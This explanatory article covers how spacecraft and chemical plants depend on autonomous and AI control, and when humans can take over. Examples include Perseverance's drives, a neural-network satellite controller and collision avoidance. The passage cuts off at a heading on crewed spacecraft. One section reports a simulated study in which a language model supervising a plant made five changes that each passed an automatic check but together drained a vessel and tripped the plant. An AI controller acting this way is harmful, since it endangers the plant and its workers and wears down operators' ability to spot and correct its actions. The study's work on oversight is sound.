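# Dependence on autonomous AI control in spacecraft and industrial systems, and whether humans can safely do without it

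## AI control, human control and the time available to take over

Automatic control uses devices to keep a machine or process in a desired state without a person operating it by hand. Spacecraft and industrial plants have depended on it for decades. A chemical plant runs day and night and has more valves than its control-room crew could turn, and a probe near Mars is too far away to steer by radio. Most of this automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. A smaller, newer part uses artificial intelligence (AI), meaning models that learned from data and software that plans its own actions. NASA's Perseverance rover, on Mars since February 2021, finds its own way around rocks for most of the distance it drives. At a synthetic-rubber plant in Japan, a program that learned by trial and error in a simulator has set valves on a distillation tower since 2022.

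A spacecraft or industrial system can lose its AI control because the software fails, an attacker disables it, a supplier or government cuts it off, or the owner decides to stop using it. Whether people can then operate the system safely depends on what other controls it has and how quickly things go wrong.

### The control loop and its layers

In a control loop, a sensor measures something, such as the level of liquid in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with the desired value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, makes the correction, and the sensor then measures the result. The loop is closed if the controller's output acts on the equipment without a person approving each step. If an operator has to read the output and enter it by hand, the controller is advisory.

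Engineers arrange these loops in three layers. The lowest layer, regulation, holds individual quantities steady from moment to moment. The middle layer, supervision, sets the regulators' targets and stops an activity that is going badly. The top layer, planning, determines what the equipment should do over the coming hours or days.

The control layers in a chemical plant differ mainly in how fast they act. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) gives a timescale of seconds for regulation and hours or a few days for the economic choice of production levels. Between them is a supervisory controller, which usually uses a model of the process to predict the effects of its actions. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant on which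 researchers have tested control schemes since the 1990s. Its regulators recalculate eleven valve positions and the speed of a stirrer every 36 seconds. A supervisor can change nine setpoints, including reactor pressure and production rate, but cannot adjust the valves directly.

Perseverance has the same three layers. For regulation, motor-control software reads the current in each motor 64 times a second and declares a fault if it stays too high (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Roving on the Edge*). For supervision, the rover uses visual odometry, which compares successive camera images to measure how far it has actually moved. The software ends the drive if the wheels turn but the rover hardly advances. Planning is split between the rover and human planners on Earth, who mark out a route as a string of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

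On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover made the first drives on Mars planned by an AI model. According to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 2026), engineers at the laboratory, which runs the rover for NASA, had Anthropic's Claude choose the waypoints from orbital images and slope data. They then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. If Claude had been unavailable that week, the human planners would have drawn the route, as they had for 28 years. AI in the planning layer is comparatively easy to do without because a plan can wait for somebody to read it, whereas a motor controller's next correction can't wait for a person.

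### Conventional automation and AI control

Conventional automation is control by rules and equations that engineers wrote explicitly. Its workhorse is the PID controller, whose whole behaviour fits on one line:

correction = P × error + I × (error added up over time) + D × (rate of change of the error)

In a PID controller, the error is the gap between the setpoint and the measurement, and P, I and D are three numbers that an engineer tunes. An interlock is simpler. For example, the Tennessee Eastman plant stops if reactor pressure passes 3,000 kilopascals. In AI control, a learned model, or software that plans and chooses among actions, determines what the equipment does, and nobody has specified in advance what it will do in each situation.

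Definitions of AI and autonomy vary. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with partners from six other countries, defines AI broadly enough to include some safety shutdown systems and ladder logic, the decades-old programming language of factory controllers, as AI that does not use machine learning. By that definition, nearly every plant already depends on AI, and whether humans can do without it is no longer a useful question. The agencies aim their advice mainly at machine learning and language models. *Robot, Take the Joystick* (Smith, Mott and Williams) quotes a NASA definition of autonomy that covers any system that reaches its goals without outside control, so a spacecraft working through a stored list of commands can be autonomous without using AI.

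Removing the AI therefore seldom means that people start operating the equipment by hand. Perseverance has a driving mode in which it follows a path sent by planners on Earth and ignores its own reading of the terrain. By December 2025 it had covered 9.9 kilometres in this mode, 23 percent of its total, and 31.9 kilometres, or 75 percent, in the mode that steers around hazards. Maimone and colleagues also give the autonomous share as over 90 percent, which does not match their own breakdown by mode. The rover's longest drive in one Martian day is 93 metres in the first mode and 403 metres with hazard avoidance. Planners choose the mode to suit the ground, so the two distances are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a rover without AI would still work but would travel less far in a day.

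Alhazmi's simulation gives a cleaner comparison. It put the plant through 13 scenarios, three times each, for 48 simulated hours. The plant hit its emergency trip in 15 of the 39 runs with only the basic regulators running, and in none when a language model (Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort) supervised those regulators. A full set of conventional control loops also prevented every trip, and the plant made more product with them than with the language model, averaging 1,123 cubic metres against 999. Engineers had tuned the loops for this plant, and the study had no human operators. Still, the AI mostly supplied a layer of conventional control that real plants often have but leave switched off.

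### Override, withdrawal and the four kinds of fallback

A person or another system overrides an AI controller by replacing its command while the controller stays installed. In a withdrawal, the controller becomes unavailable for an extended period, through choice, failure, attack or somebody else's decision. An operator who overrides the controller for ten minutes can then hand control back, but whatever takes over after a withdrawal has to keep working for weeks or months, on night shifts as well as day shifts.

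Overriding an autonomous system can itself cause harm. Smith and colleagues interviewed five people who work on space robots. One described a company that let humans abort an operation to build trust in the system, although an abort at the wrong moment could put the spacecraft in more danger.

Whatever takes over when AI control stops is the fallback, and there are four kinds:

- **Conventional automation.** The older control loops resume. At the Japanese tower, as Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes in an article that the AI's supplier sponsored, operators can stop the AI and return to the plant's ordinary control system, whose alarms and interlocks stay active throughout.
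- **A safe state.** This is a condition the system can hold for some time without harm. A spacecraft has its safe mode, in which it suspends its work and waits for instructions. A plant can shut down, or it can "park" at a low, stable production rate. Parking is often preferable, since an emergency shutdown stops production and puts stress of its own on the equipment.
- **A second autonomous system.** It can react as fast as the first, which no person can. It helps only if it does not share the first system's faults. In Alhazmi's study the software that checked the language model's proposals relied on the same process simulator that the model consulted, so an error in the simulator could have misled both.
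- **A person.** An operator, a flight controller or an astronaut takes over, with or without instruments to help.

Real designs usually use several of these in sequence, with a person as the last resort. CISA advises plant owners to set thresholds at which control drops back to non-AI systems, and to write into their emergency procedures how staff would bypass or replace the AI. The first question is whether the person could act in time.

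### The condition for a human takeover

A person can take over from a failing controller only if

detection + diagnosis and decision + signal travel + action < time to effect

The left side is the response time. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a remedy, get the command to the equipment, and wait for the valve or thruster to act. When that person is far away, the signal delay counts twice, because data about the fault has to reach them before they can send a command back. The right side is the time from the start of the fault until its harm can no longer be prevented.

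Both fields already use this idea. Process engineers use the term "process safety time", which EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, defines in *Process Safety Time* as the time from a failure to the hazardous event that follows if no safety function acts. In *From Space to Street*, a talk on crewed Mars missions, Vera (2025) puts "time-to-effect" first among the criteria that NASA's flight controllers use to decide what to do. The condition does not always hold, even for software. NASA accepts in its software engineering handbook that some catastrophic faults will escape detection or isolation until it is too late.

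When a procedure takes longer than the time available, people can sometimes shorten it. After the explosion on Apollo 13 in 1970, mission control believed that the last fuel cell would give power for another 18 minutes. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module and save the navigation data from the main ship's computer, which normally took about 20 minutes. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) describes how mission control rewrote the procedure as the crew carried it out, dropping steps to make it fit.

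Operators can also fail when they have enough time. According to Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), an operator typically fails once in every ten times action is needed, and a designer may claim a rate no better than one in a hundred. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* therefore credits an ordinary alarm and operator with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. To claim a larger reduction, a designer must treat the arrangement as a safety instrumented system, the separate shutdown equipment that is subject to far stricter rules.

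### Three cases

Perseverance entered the Martian atmosphere at nearly 20,000 kilometres an hour and landed about seven minutes later. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel one way. The delay varies between roughly 3 and 22 minutes as the planets move, though *IP in Deep Space* (Blanchet, Eddy and Eubanks, 2026) gives a range of 4 to 24. On landing day it was 11 minutes 22 seconds, according to NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021). When the signal that the rover had entered the atmosphere reached Earth, the rover had already been on the ground for more than four minutes.

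For a command from Earth to correct a fault during the landing, news of the fault has to reach Earth and the command has to travel back. The round trip takes 22 minutes 44 seconds, more than three times the length of the whole landing, not counting the time engineers need to decide what to do. Even at Mars's closest approach, signal travel would take six of the landing's seven minutes, so engineers could rescue the landing only from a fault in the first minute, and only if they understood it almost at once. If the one-way delay is longer than three and a half minutes, no command can arrive in time. The spacecraft cannot stop halfway down and wait, so any fallback has to be on board, though it need not be AI. A landing has to run itself because of the distance, and this was also true for spacecraft that had only stored commands.

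On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in about 4 hours 24 minutes, its longest drive until then, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). At that speed, a little over a metre and a half a minute, the rover would reach a rock ten metres ahead in about six minutes. A radio signal takes 25 minutes to make the round trip at Mars's average distance, and the rover would cover some 39 metres in that time, so a driver steering it from Earth with a joystick would hit the rock.

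But a rover can stop and wait for help. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that its visual odometry had nothing to track. The software halted the drive on two separate days, and the rover stayed put while people on Earth worked out why. Five Martian days after the second halt, planners sent instructions that disabled the usual protection and required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover was designed to be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without making progress. The firm ground gave them extra confidence. A rover can sit on firm ground for days without harm, so it loses driving time, but people have so long to take over that the radio delay hardly matters. This depends on something on board detecting the problem and stopping the wheels, which fairly simple conventional software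 can do.

A distillation tower separates liquids by their boiling points. Before the AI arrived at the ENEOS Materials plant, operators adjusted two of the tower's valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The control room and the tower share a site, so the signal delay is negligible. The 15-minute interval shows how often operators made adjustments, but nobody has published how long a missed adjustment would take to have an effect. It would first let the level drift and waste some heat, and alarms and interlocks would still help prevent an accident, so the time available to take over is probably longer than 15 minutes. Operators did this job until 2022 and could resume it tomorrow if they have kept the skill. They would have to make about 96 rounds of adjustments a day, and the plant would use somewhat more steam.

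Whether a function needs autonomous control depends on how fast its faults do damage and whether the equipment has a safe state in which to stop. The need therefore varies within spacecraft and among plants. The same rover on the same planet needed autonomous control to land but not to drive. In one of Alhazmi's plant scenarios, a change in the feed takes about four hours to push the reactor to its pressure trip, long enough for a shift supervisor to call in an expert. An engineering analysis in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) considers another kind of plant, where a failure of the water spray that cools a steam line overheats the steam and then the pipe within seconds to minutes. An operator away from the controls could not prevent the damage, so the designers chose an automatic trip.

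### Wiener's argument of 1960

As early as December 1959, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued in a lecture against the belief that humans can always intervene in a machine they have made. *Science* published the lecture in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the man who wrote it.

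Wiener warned that people may criticise a machine too late, though he granted that they can in principle understand and criticise any machine they build. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before the brakes take effect. Operators need information as well as quick reactions, because human action is a feedback loop. Wiener compared an operator who lacks information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up without a sense of where their body is. If a machine takes in data faster than people can follow, they may not know when to switch it off until it is too late. He concluded that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can step in, its makers had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

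The takeover condition makes this argument more exact, and in places narrower. The danger depends on how the response time compares with the time to effect, rather than on speed alone. Perseverance's motor software reads each motor's current 64 times a second, faster than any person could react, but this causes no concern because other software catches its errors and the rover can stand still. In Wiener's sentence, "irrevocable" matters as much as "fast" because it describes equipment with no safe state. One of his own examples involves nothing fast. A bottle factory runs at maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Six months was ample time to shut the factory, but the owner did not detect the problem.

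Operators can have hours to take over and still see no clear reason to. In one of Alhazmi's runs, a language model called GLM-5.2 faced a disturbance that the plant would have absorbed unaided. The model diagnosed a complicated fault and made five changes over about five and a half hours, each of which passed an automatic check that simulated the next six hours. Together, the changes set the liquid levels swinging until one vessel drained and the plant tripped, twelve and a half hours after the first change. An operator would have had half a day to intervene but, for much of that time, no single change to object to. CISA has a related concern about AI that acts directly on control, and urges caution because problems can grow before operators are aware of them. Where AI does rewrite control logic, the agencies suggest building in safety thresholds and independent sensor readings that bring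 in a person.

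## Navigation and operation of uncrewed spacecraft

Nearly all the software that steers uncrewed spacecraft works without machine learning. It matches photographs to maps, scores possible paths and calculates collision risks using methods engineers wrote out in full. Some of it still counts as AI control because it chooses among actions. Models trained on data have done two of the jobs described below on real missions. A neural network pointed a small German satellite for minutes at a time in late 2025, and Claude chose the waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives.

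Stahl (2025) points out in *Exploration on autopilot* that every active space mission still relies on human control, with teams on Earth planning trajectories and picking the rocks a rover should sample. Software takes over when radio signals would take too long or there are too many decisions for people to make.

### Terrain-relative navigation

A spacecraft's estimate of its own position during descent to Mars can be wrong by more than three kilometres. That hardly matters above a plain, but Perseverance's landing site in Jezero Crater had cliffs, rocks and dune fields that the rover could never have driven out of, according to *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022). Terrain-relative navigation reduces the error by comparing photographs of the ground with a map stored on board.

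People do part of this job before launch. They build the map from orbital images, mark the hazards and list safe places to land. The rest happens in seconds under the parachute, in steps that Johnson (2021), in *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System*, sets out:

1. From a height of up to 4,200 metres, a downward-facing camera takes about one picture a second, while gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the craft's motion 200 times a second.
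2. The computer looks for five large landmarks in each of the first three pictures. These matches remove an initial error of up to 3.2 kilometres.
3. It then looks for as many as 150 smaller landmarks in each new picture, throws out matches that disagree with the rest, and merges the others with the motion data. The error should fall below 40 metres within about ten seconds.
4. A second program, Safe Target Selection, picks the safest spot that the lander has the fuel to reach, and the engines steer there.

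The computer matches the images by ordinary correlation, sliding a patch of one across the other to find where the patterns of light and dark agree best. This requires textured ground and shadows like those on the map. Johnson's limits include a sun between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon, a craft tilted by less than 45 degrees, and ground that rises and falls by less than 150 metres. An accurate position is also no help if the hazard map is wrong. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* therefore divides the permitted landing error among targeting, knowledge of position and steering.

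On 18 February 2021, Perseverance landed five metres from its target, within the 60 metres allowed. If its navigation system had failed to match camera images to its map, the older landing equipment inherited from the Curiosity mission could still have completed the descent, but without steering around hazards. Controllers could not have supplied the missing position because each signal took more than 11 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth. They could only have helped years earlier, by choosing a flatter site with less interesting geology.

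### Rover driving with AutoNav

A rover on the ground can stop and wait, so the main reason to automate its driving is to cover more distance. Perseverance's self-driving software, AutoNav, was developed from a program on the Spirit and Opportunity rovers. *Neural Radiance Maps for Extraterrestrial Navigation and Path Planning* (2026) describes how the older version turned camera images into a map of how hard each patch of ground would be to cross, chose a short arc, drove it and repeated the process. Perseverance's version, ENav, runs these steps in parallel.

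ENav works out distances from pairs of images taken side by side, builds a height map, and ranks possible paths by how promising they look. A routine called Approximate Clearance Evaluation then checks whether the rover could follow each path safely, as *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) explains. ENav then outputs the next manoeuvre towards the goal. It looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, so a person or another system has to choose the general route.

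*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rover's AutoNav software evaluated 88 percent of the 17.7 kilometres that Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. Curiosity has driven only about 6.2 percent of its distance autonomously, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). NASA estimates that Perseverance crossed a half-kilometre boulder field in about a third of the time its other rovers would have needed. Part of the difference comes from Perseverance's second processor, which has a chip that speeds up image work, and from its planners, who schedule long drives between sampling sites.

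A height map shows rocks and slopes but not how soft the ground is. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that wheels can slip or sink on terrain whose shape looks safe. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. The paper proposes using a learned estimate of how passable the ground is alongside the height map. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* had earlier used simulations to test learned rules for sorting the list of paths before the same clearance check. A rover that lost either addition would still have its conventional hazard check.

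### The drives that Claude planned

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers prepared Claude for the two drives of December 2025 by giving it data and experience from years of driving. Claude then examined the overhead images, built a route from ten-metre segments, criticised the route and revised it. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the format that the Mars team uses for its rovers.

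People checked the plan twice, once in the team's everyday simulator and once by reading it. JPL describes the route as made without input from human route planners, but Anthropic reports that the engineers made minor changes. One stretch of the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided that stretch more finely. The rover then covered the 456 metres in two drives, with AutoNav available to steer around obstacles between the waypoints.

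The engineers estimate that planning with Claude will take half as long. The model's supplier published this forecast, which is based on two drives. Neither organisation has published a comparison with routes that human planners drew for the same ground. Human review mattered at the ripples, where people corrected the plan using evidence that the model lacked. If they stopped reviewing such plans, the remaining safeguards would be the simulator and AutoNav, and neither deals fully with soft sand.

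### Orbit determination without GPS

Satellites near Earth usually find their position from GPS. Ground stations track probes farther out by measuring their distance and speed by radio, and navigators calculate their orbits. NASA says this requires near-constant communication and "a standing army of people". It plans to test an onboard alternative, AstroNav, in lunar orbit in late 2027.

In August 2026 NASA announced results from another alternative, FALCON, on Starling, a group of four small satellites it launched in 2023. FALCON uses the satellites' star trackers, cameras that most spacecraft carry to work out which way they are facing. It matches moving points of light in the pictures to an onboard catalogue of about 20,000 satellites and pieces of debris, then calculates Starling's own orbit from the directions of the objects it identifies.

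A picture gives an object's direction but not its distance. A series of pictures narrows the possible distances, because gravity allows only certain orbits that match those directions at those times. *Starling Formation-Flying Optical Experiment* (Kruger, D'Amico and Hwang, 2024) describes an earlier test of a related method, in which the four satellites navigated by sighting one another. FALCON extends this method to objects outside the group. In a separate test, FALCON improved the known orbits of more than 200 objects in three days without help from operators.

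NASA calls this the first time a spacecraft with optical cameras has determined its orbit from other objects in space. It has given no figure for the accuracy of Starling's own position, so it is not yet clear whether FALCON could replace GPS for a demanding task. The method can fail if the software identifies the wrong object or if the catalogue is out of date. It also still depends partly on Earth, because the US Department of War maintains the catalogue. NASA describes the matching and orbit calculation but does not mention a learned model.

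Ground staff can navigate and operate uncrewed spacecraft, and already do so for deep-space missions. An undisturbed orbit stays predictable for some time, which gives them hours or days to work, except in the last stages of a flyby or landing. Howell (2026), in *NASA satellites ace world's 1st 'lost-in-space' GPS-free navigation experiment*, reports that NASA has extended its Starling mission until at least 2028.

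### A neural network that pointed a satellite

A satellite also has to turn itself to face its target, and most satellites use a short formula to do this. InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from two German universities, uses a conventional PID controller without the integral term. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe replacing this controller with a neural network for short experiments. They believe this was the first time an AI controller had turned a spacecraft in orbit.

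The network receives 39 numbers once a second, including the pointing error, the rate of turn, the speeds of the satellite's three reaction wheels and the local magnetic field. It outputs a torque for each wheel. When a wheel speeds up, the satellite turns the other way. The network is about 105 kilobytes, which is tiny by current standards, and one calculation takes 38 milliseconds on the satellite's processor.

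The team trained the network entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score. The network gained points for approaching the target and lost points for spinning fast. The simulator varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 percent so that the network would not depend on one exact model. The real satellite still differed from the simulation. Its wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, a delay the simulator had never included.

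The first test, on 30 October 2025, took place during a single pass over the ground station. The satellite came within one degree of its target on all three axes after 114 seconds and held that direction for the remaining four and a half minutes. For later tests, the team trained the network further, with penalties for fast rotation and jerky commands. On 17 December, the network completed seven identical turns to within one degree. The conventional controller had completed three of seven two days earlier. On a set of six different turns, the network reached the target all six times and the conventional controller twice.

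These scores make the network look too good by comparison. Nobody had tuned the conventional controller for one-degree accuracy, because InnoCube's mission only needs its antennas to point within 90 degrees of the right direction and a laser reflector within 17. Djebko and colleagues include the conventional controller's results for context, not as a direct comparison. They also measured direction only with gyroscopes, so the tests show how well the satellite turned relative to its starting position, not where it pointed in the sky. The network took longer to settle in orbit than in simulation and gave the wheels rougher commands.

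A separate program, the Safety Cage, monitored every test. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second, or a wheel exceeded its speed limit, the Safety Cage would switch off the controller and leave the satellite idle until operators reset it. No experiment triggered it. Idling is safe for InnoCube because it has solar panels on every long side and generates power even while it tumbles. A satellite with panels on only one side would need a different fallback. The mission would lose almost nothing without this network, since the conventional controller already meets its needs.

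### Onboard planning since Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA put its Deep Space 1 probe under the control of Remote Agent, an AI program that received goals instead of a list of commands. One part turned the goals into a schedule, and a second issued the commands to carry it out. A third compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft, worked out which component had probably failed and proposed a way around the failure. Engineers had written the model by hand, so Remote Agent did not use machine learning.

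The program handled the faults that engineers simulated, including a thruster that appeared stuck. On its second day, however, it stopped unexpectedly and left the ion engine running past the planned time. Two of its threads had each begun waiting for the other, a timing error that ground testing had missed. The team halted the experiment, found the cause, and met the remaining goals in a shorter experiment a few days later. An ion engine pushes so gently that a delay of some hours did no damage, and people could intervene because the probe still accepted commands from Earth.

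Later missions used software for narrower planning jobs. From 2003, NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite could detect an eruption or a flood in its images and reschedule itself to look again. NASA's Mars rovers, starting with Opportunity, use wide-angle pictures to pick targets for close-up photographs, as Stahl notes. In a recent test at a Mars-like site on Earth, a rover that planned its own work finished a science campaign 80 percent faster than one run by traditional methods. People still write detailed schedules for the Mars rovers almost every day, and a mission that loses its onboard planner can return to this practice. It would do less each day and miss events that end before the next commands arrive, such as a passing dust devil.

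### Fault protection and safe mode

Fault protection runs on every major spacecraft, mostly as conventional automation. Monitors compare temperatures, voltages, rotation rates and signals from other computers with fixed limits. To avoid reacting to one bad reading, a monitor usually waits until a value has stayed out of range for a set time. The software then tries a local remedy, such as switching to a spare unit. If this fails or the fault is serious, the software puts the spacecraft into safe mode. The spacecraft then stops its science work, turns off nonessential equipment, points its solar panels at the Sun and an antenna towards Earth, and waits.

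New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Its main computer had been compressing pictures while storing the commands for the flyby, and the two tasks overloaded it. The spacecraft switched to its spare computer and radioed Earth. Each signal took about four and a half hours to travel one way. The team restored normal operations by 7 July, losing some observations but not the flyby. If the spacecraft had relied on controllers for the first response, their commands would have taken about nine hours to arrive after the fault.

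Spacecraft cannot rely on safe mode during some operations, such as entering orbit or landing. A probe that stops its engine halfway through entering orbit may fly past the planet, so for these operations engineers make the software continue through faults that would normally halt it. For crewed craft, NASA's *HR-39* requires vital functions to keep working even if contact with Earth fails and the crew cannot act.

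Human intervention during a recovery can also worsen the problem. In June 1998, controllers of SOHO, a European and American solar observatory, misinterpreted conflicting readings from two gyroscopes and switched off the working one. The other was not running, so it showed almost no rotation. The spacecraft spun faster, its solar panels turned away from the Sun, and it lost power. An investigation by the two space agencies traced the loss to ground errors, including a hurried diagnosis. The spacecraft could have stayed in its emergency mode while the team investigated the fault. Engineers regained contact after several weeks.

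### Collision avoidance in large constellations

A satellite operator predicts where its satellites will be over the coming days and how uncertain each prediction is. A screening service then looks for close approaches. For the United States this is the 19th Space Defense Squadron, which runs its checks every eight hours. For each approach, software calculates the probability of a collision. If the two objects would touch when their centres came within a distance R, and the uncertainty σ is the same in every direction and much larger than R, then approximately

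probability = R² / (2σ²) × exp(−d² / (2σ²))

where d is the predicted distance at the closest point. Suppose that R is 10 metres, σ is 100 metres and d is 400 metres. The probability is then about 1.7 in a million.

If the probability of a collision exceeds a threshold, the satellite fires its thruster to change its orbit slightly. Many operators use a threshold of one in 10,000. SpaceX (2026) uses 3 in 10 million for its Starlink internet satellites and also moves them for some approaches based on distance alone. In the example, a Starlink satellite would move and many others would not. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, lists Starlink's avoidance system as an example of autonomy made possible by AI, but SpaceX describes the system in terms of thresholds and shared data and does not mention a learned model.

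Starlink satellites made 207,152 collision-avoidance manoeuvres between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. Each of the newer satellites makes about 46 a year. The previous half-year's total was 148,696, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The count depends on the threshold for manoeuvring as well as on traffic. SpaceX had already lowered its threshold when it reported 144,404 manoeuvres for an earlier half-year, and de Selding warned in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that this made it hard to judge from the numbers how dangerous orbit had become.

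Very few of the manoeuvres prevented a crash. If every approach had carried the threshold risk, ignoring all 207,152 would have caused about 0.06 collisions in six months. The true figure is probably higher because some approaches were riskier than the threshold, though SpaceX does not publish the distribution of risks. The company moves its satellites early and often because one collision could scatter debris through orbits that thousands of them use.

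The calculation's accuracy depends on the data that other operators share. SpaceX has received predicted paths that dip into the ground for satellites in stable circular orbits, and others whose stated uncertainty was too small. In the example above, if the other operator's data made σ look like 50 metres instead of 100, the formula would give a probability of less than one in a trillion, and neither satellite would move. According to SpaceX, some operators, often Chinese and Russian ones, also manoeuvre without warning or supply no contact details. Two satellites that both dodge can steer into each other, so SpaceX has agreements with some operators on who moves when. The operator of a satellite passing through Starlink's orbits is responsible for avoiding a collision while the approach is still far off, and SpaceX takes over nearer the time.

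People could make these decisions, and for small fleets they do, because warnings usually come hours or days ahead. The difficulty for Starlink is the number of cases. If each took an analyst one hour, SpaceX would need about 140 analysts working eight hours every day of the year. It could reduce the work by adopting the looser industry threshold, but that would increase the risk. A satellite also cannot stop and wait, because if it stops manoeuvring it keeps crossing other orbits until it falls into the atmosphere.

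### DART, Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R

The three best-documented failures of spacecraft autonomy involved conventional software that had a wrong estimate of the spacecraft's position. None of the three spacecraft used a learned model to steer.

DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, was a NASA spacecraft that was to approach an old satellite without human guidance in April 2005. According to the published summary of NASA's investigation, the software compared its predicted position and speed with GPS readings. When the two disagreed too much, it discarded its estimate and started again from the GPS data. The receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second, so the software kept resetting its estimate, and DART wasted fuel on needless corrections. When DART hit the satellite at 1.5 metres a second, its software estimated that the satellite was 130 metres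 away and receding. The collision-avoidance routine used the same estimate, so it could not prevent the impact.

Staff on the ground could see that DART was using too much fuel, but they could not intervene because its designers had given it no means of receiving commands. The radio delay was a small fraction of a second and the approach was slow, so with a command link and a ground station in range, they could probably have ordered a retreat.

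Schiaparelli, a European test lander, reached Mars on 19 October 2016. When its parachute opened, the craft swung harder than expected, and its rotation sensor stayed at its maximum reading for about a second. The software treated that reading as the true rate when it calculated the lander's orientation, so its estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down. It then combined this estimate with a correct radar distance and calculated that the lander was below the surface of Mars, when it was still about 3.7 kilometres above it. The lander released its parachute, fired its engines for three seconds instead of about thirty, and hit the ground some 34 seconds after they stopped. A signal took nearly ten minutes to reach Earth, so controllers could not have intervened in time.

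The European Space Agency's inquiry recommended simple plausibility checks, such as rejecting an altitude that is negative or that falls from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. The loss of Hakuto-R, a lander from the Japanese company ispace, shows that such checks can also reject correct readings. On 25 April 2023 the lander flew over the rim of a lunar crater, where the ground dropped by about three kilometres. Its radar correctly measured the sudden jump in height, but the reading differed so much from the software's own estimate that the software classed the radar as faulty and ignored it. The estimate reached zero while the lander was still about five kilometres up. The lander kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out, and then fell.

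A signal takes only 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so distance did not rule out a rescue. But the altitude reported to controllers approached zero at about the expected time. To save the lander, they would have had to realise that the rejected radar was right, make the software accept it again, and have enough fuel left for another five kilometres, which was hardly possible in the minutes available. There was a better opportunity to prevent the crash before launch, because ispace's simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new approach after it moved the landing site. Checking for physically impossible values, as ESA proposed, is safer than checking against the software's own expectation, which may itself be wrong.

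### A mission planned without ground commands

AstroForge, an American asteroid-mining company, plans to launch a spacecraft called Autonomy-1 in 2027. The company intends it to complete its whole mission after separating from the rocket "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). DART's one-day mission in 2005 had a similar aim. A spacecraft that needs no commands can still carry a receiver for emergencies, which DART lacked and its controllers could have used.

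### Replacing the software from the ground

For most functions, ground staff have hours or days to act, and the losses are distance, observations or working time. The table assumes the spacecraft is otherwise working normally and can receive commands.

| Function | Learned model in use? | Can ground staff replace the software? | Loss of performance | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a landing spot during descent | No | No; they can only pick a flatter site beforehand | Hazardous sites become much riskier | None |
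| Driving around obstacles | No; researchers have proposed additions | Yes, by sending exact paths | Shorter drives each day | Yes, parked on firm ground |
| Planning a rover's route | Yes, for two drives | Yes, as they normally do | Planning takes about twice as long, by the engineers' estimate | Yes, the rover waits |
| Determining an orbit | None reported for FALCON | Yes, with tracking stations | More staff and antenna time, slower updates | Usually, but not just before a flyby or landing |
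| Pointing a satellite | Yes, in InnoCube's experiments | Not second by second; the conventional controller can | Looser pointing, which InnoCube tolerates | Yes for InnoCube, which can tumble safely |
| Scheduling activities | Not in Remote Agent | Yes, as they normally do | Less work each day, missed short events | Yes, in most phases |
| Detecting and containing faults | Mostly no | Only for slow faults | A fast fault can destroy the craft before staff know of it | Safe mode, except during critical manoeuvres |
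| Avoiding collisions | None reported for Starlink | Yes for small fleets; for Starlink only with many analysts or a looser threshold | Higher labour costs or more collision risk | None that lasts while the satellite stays in a crowded orbit |

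## Crewed spacecraft and the loss of real-time help from Earth

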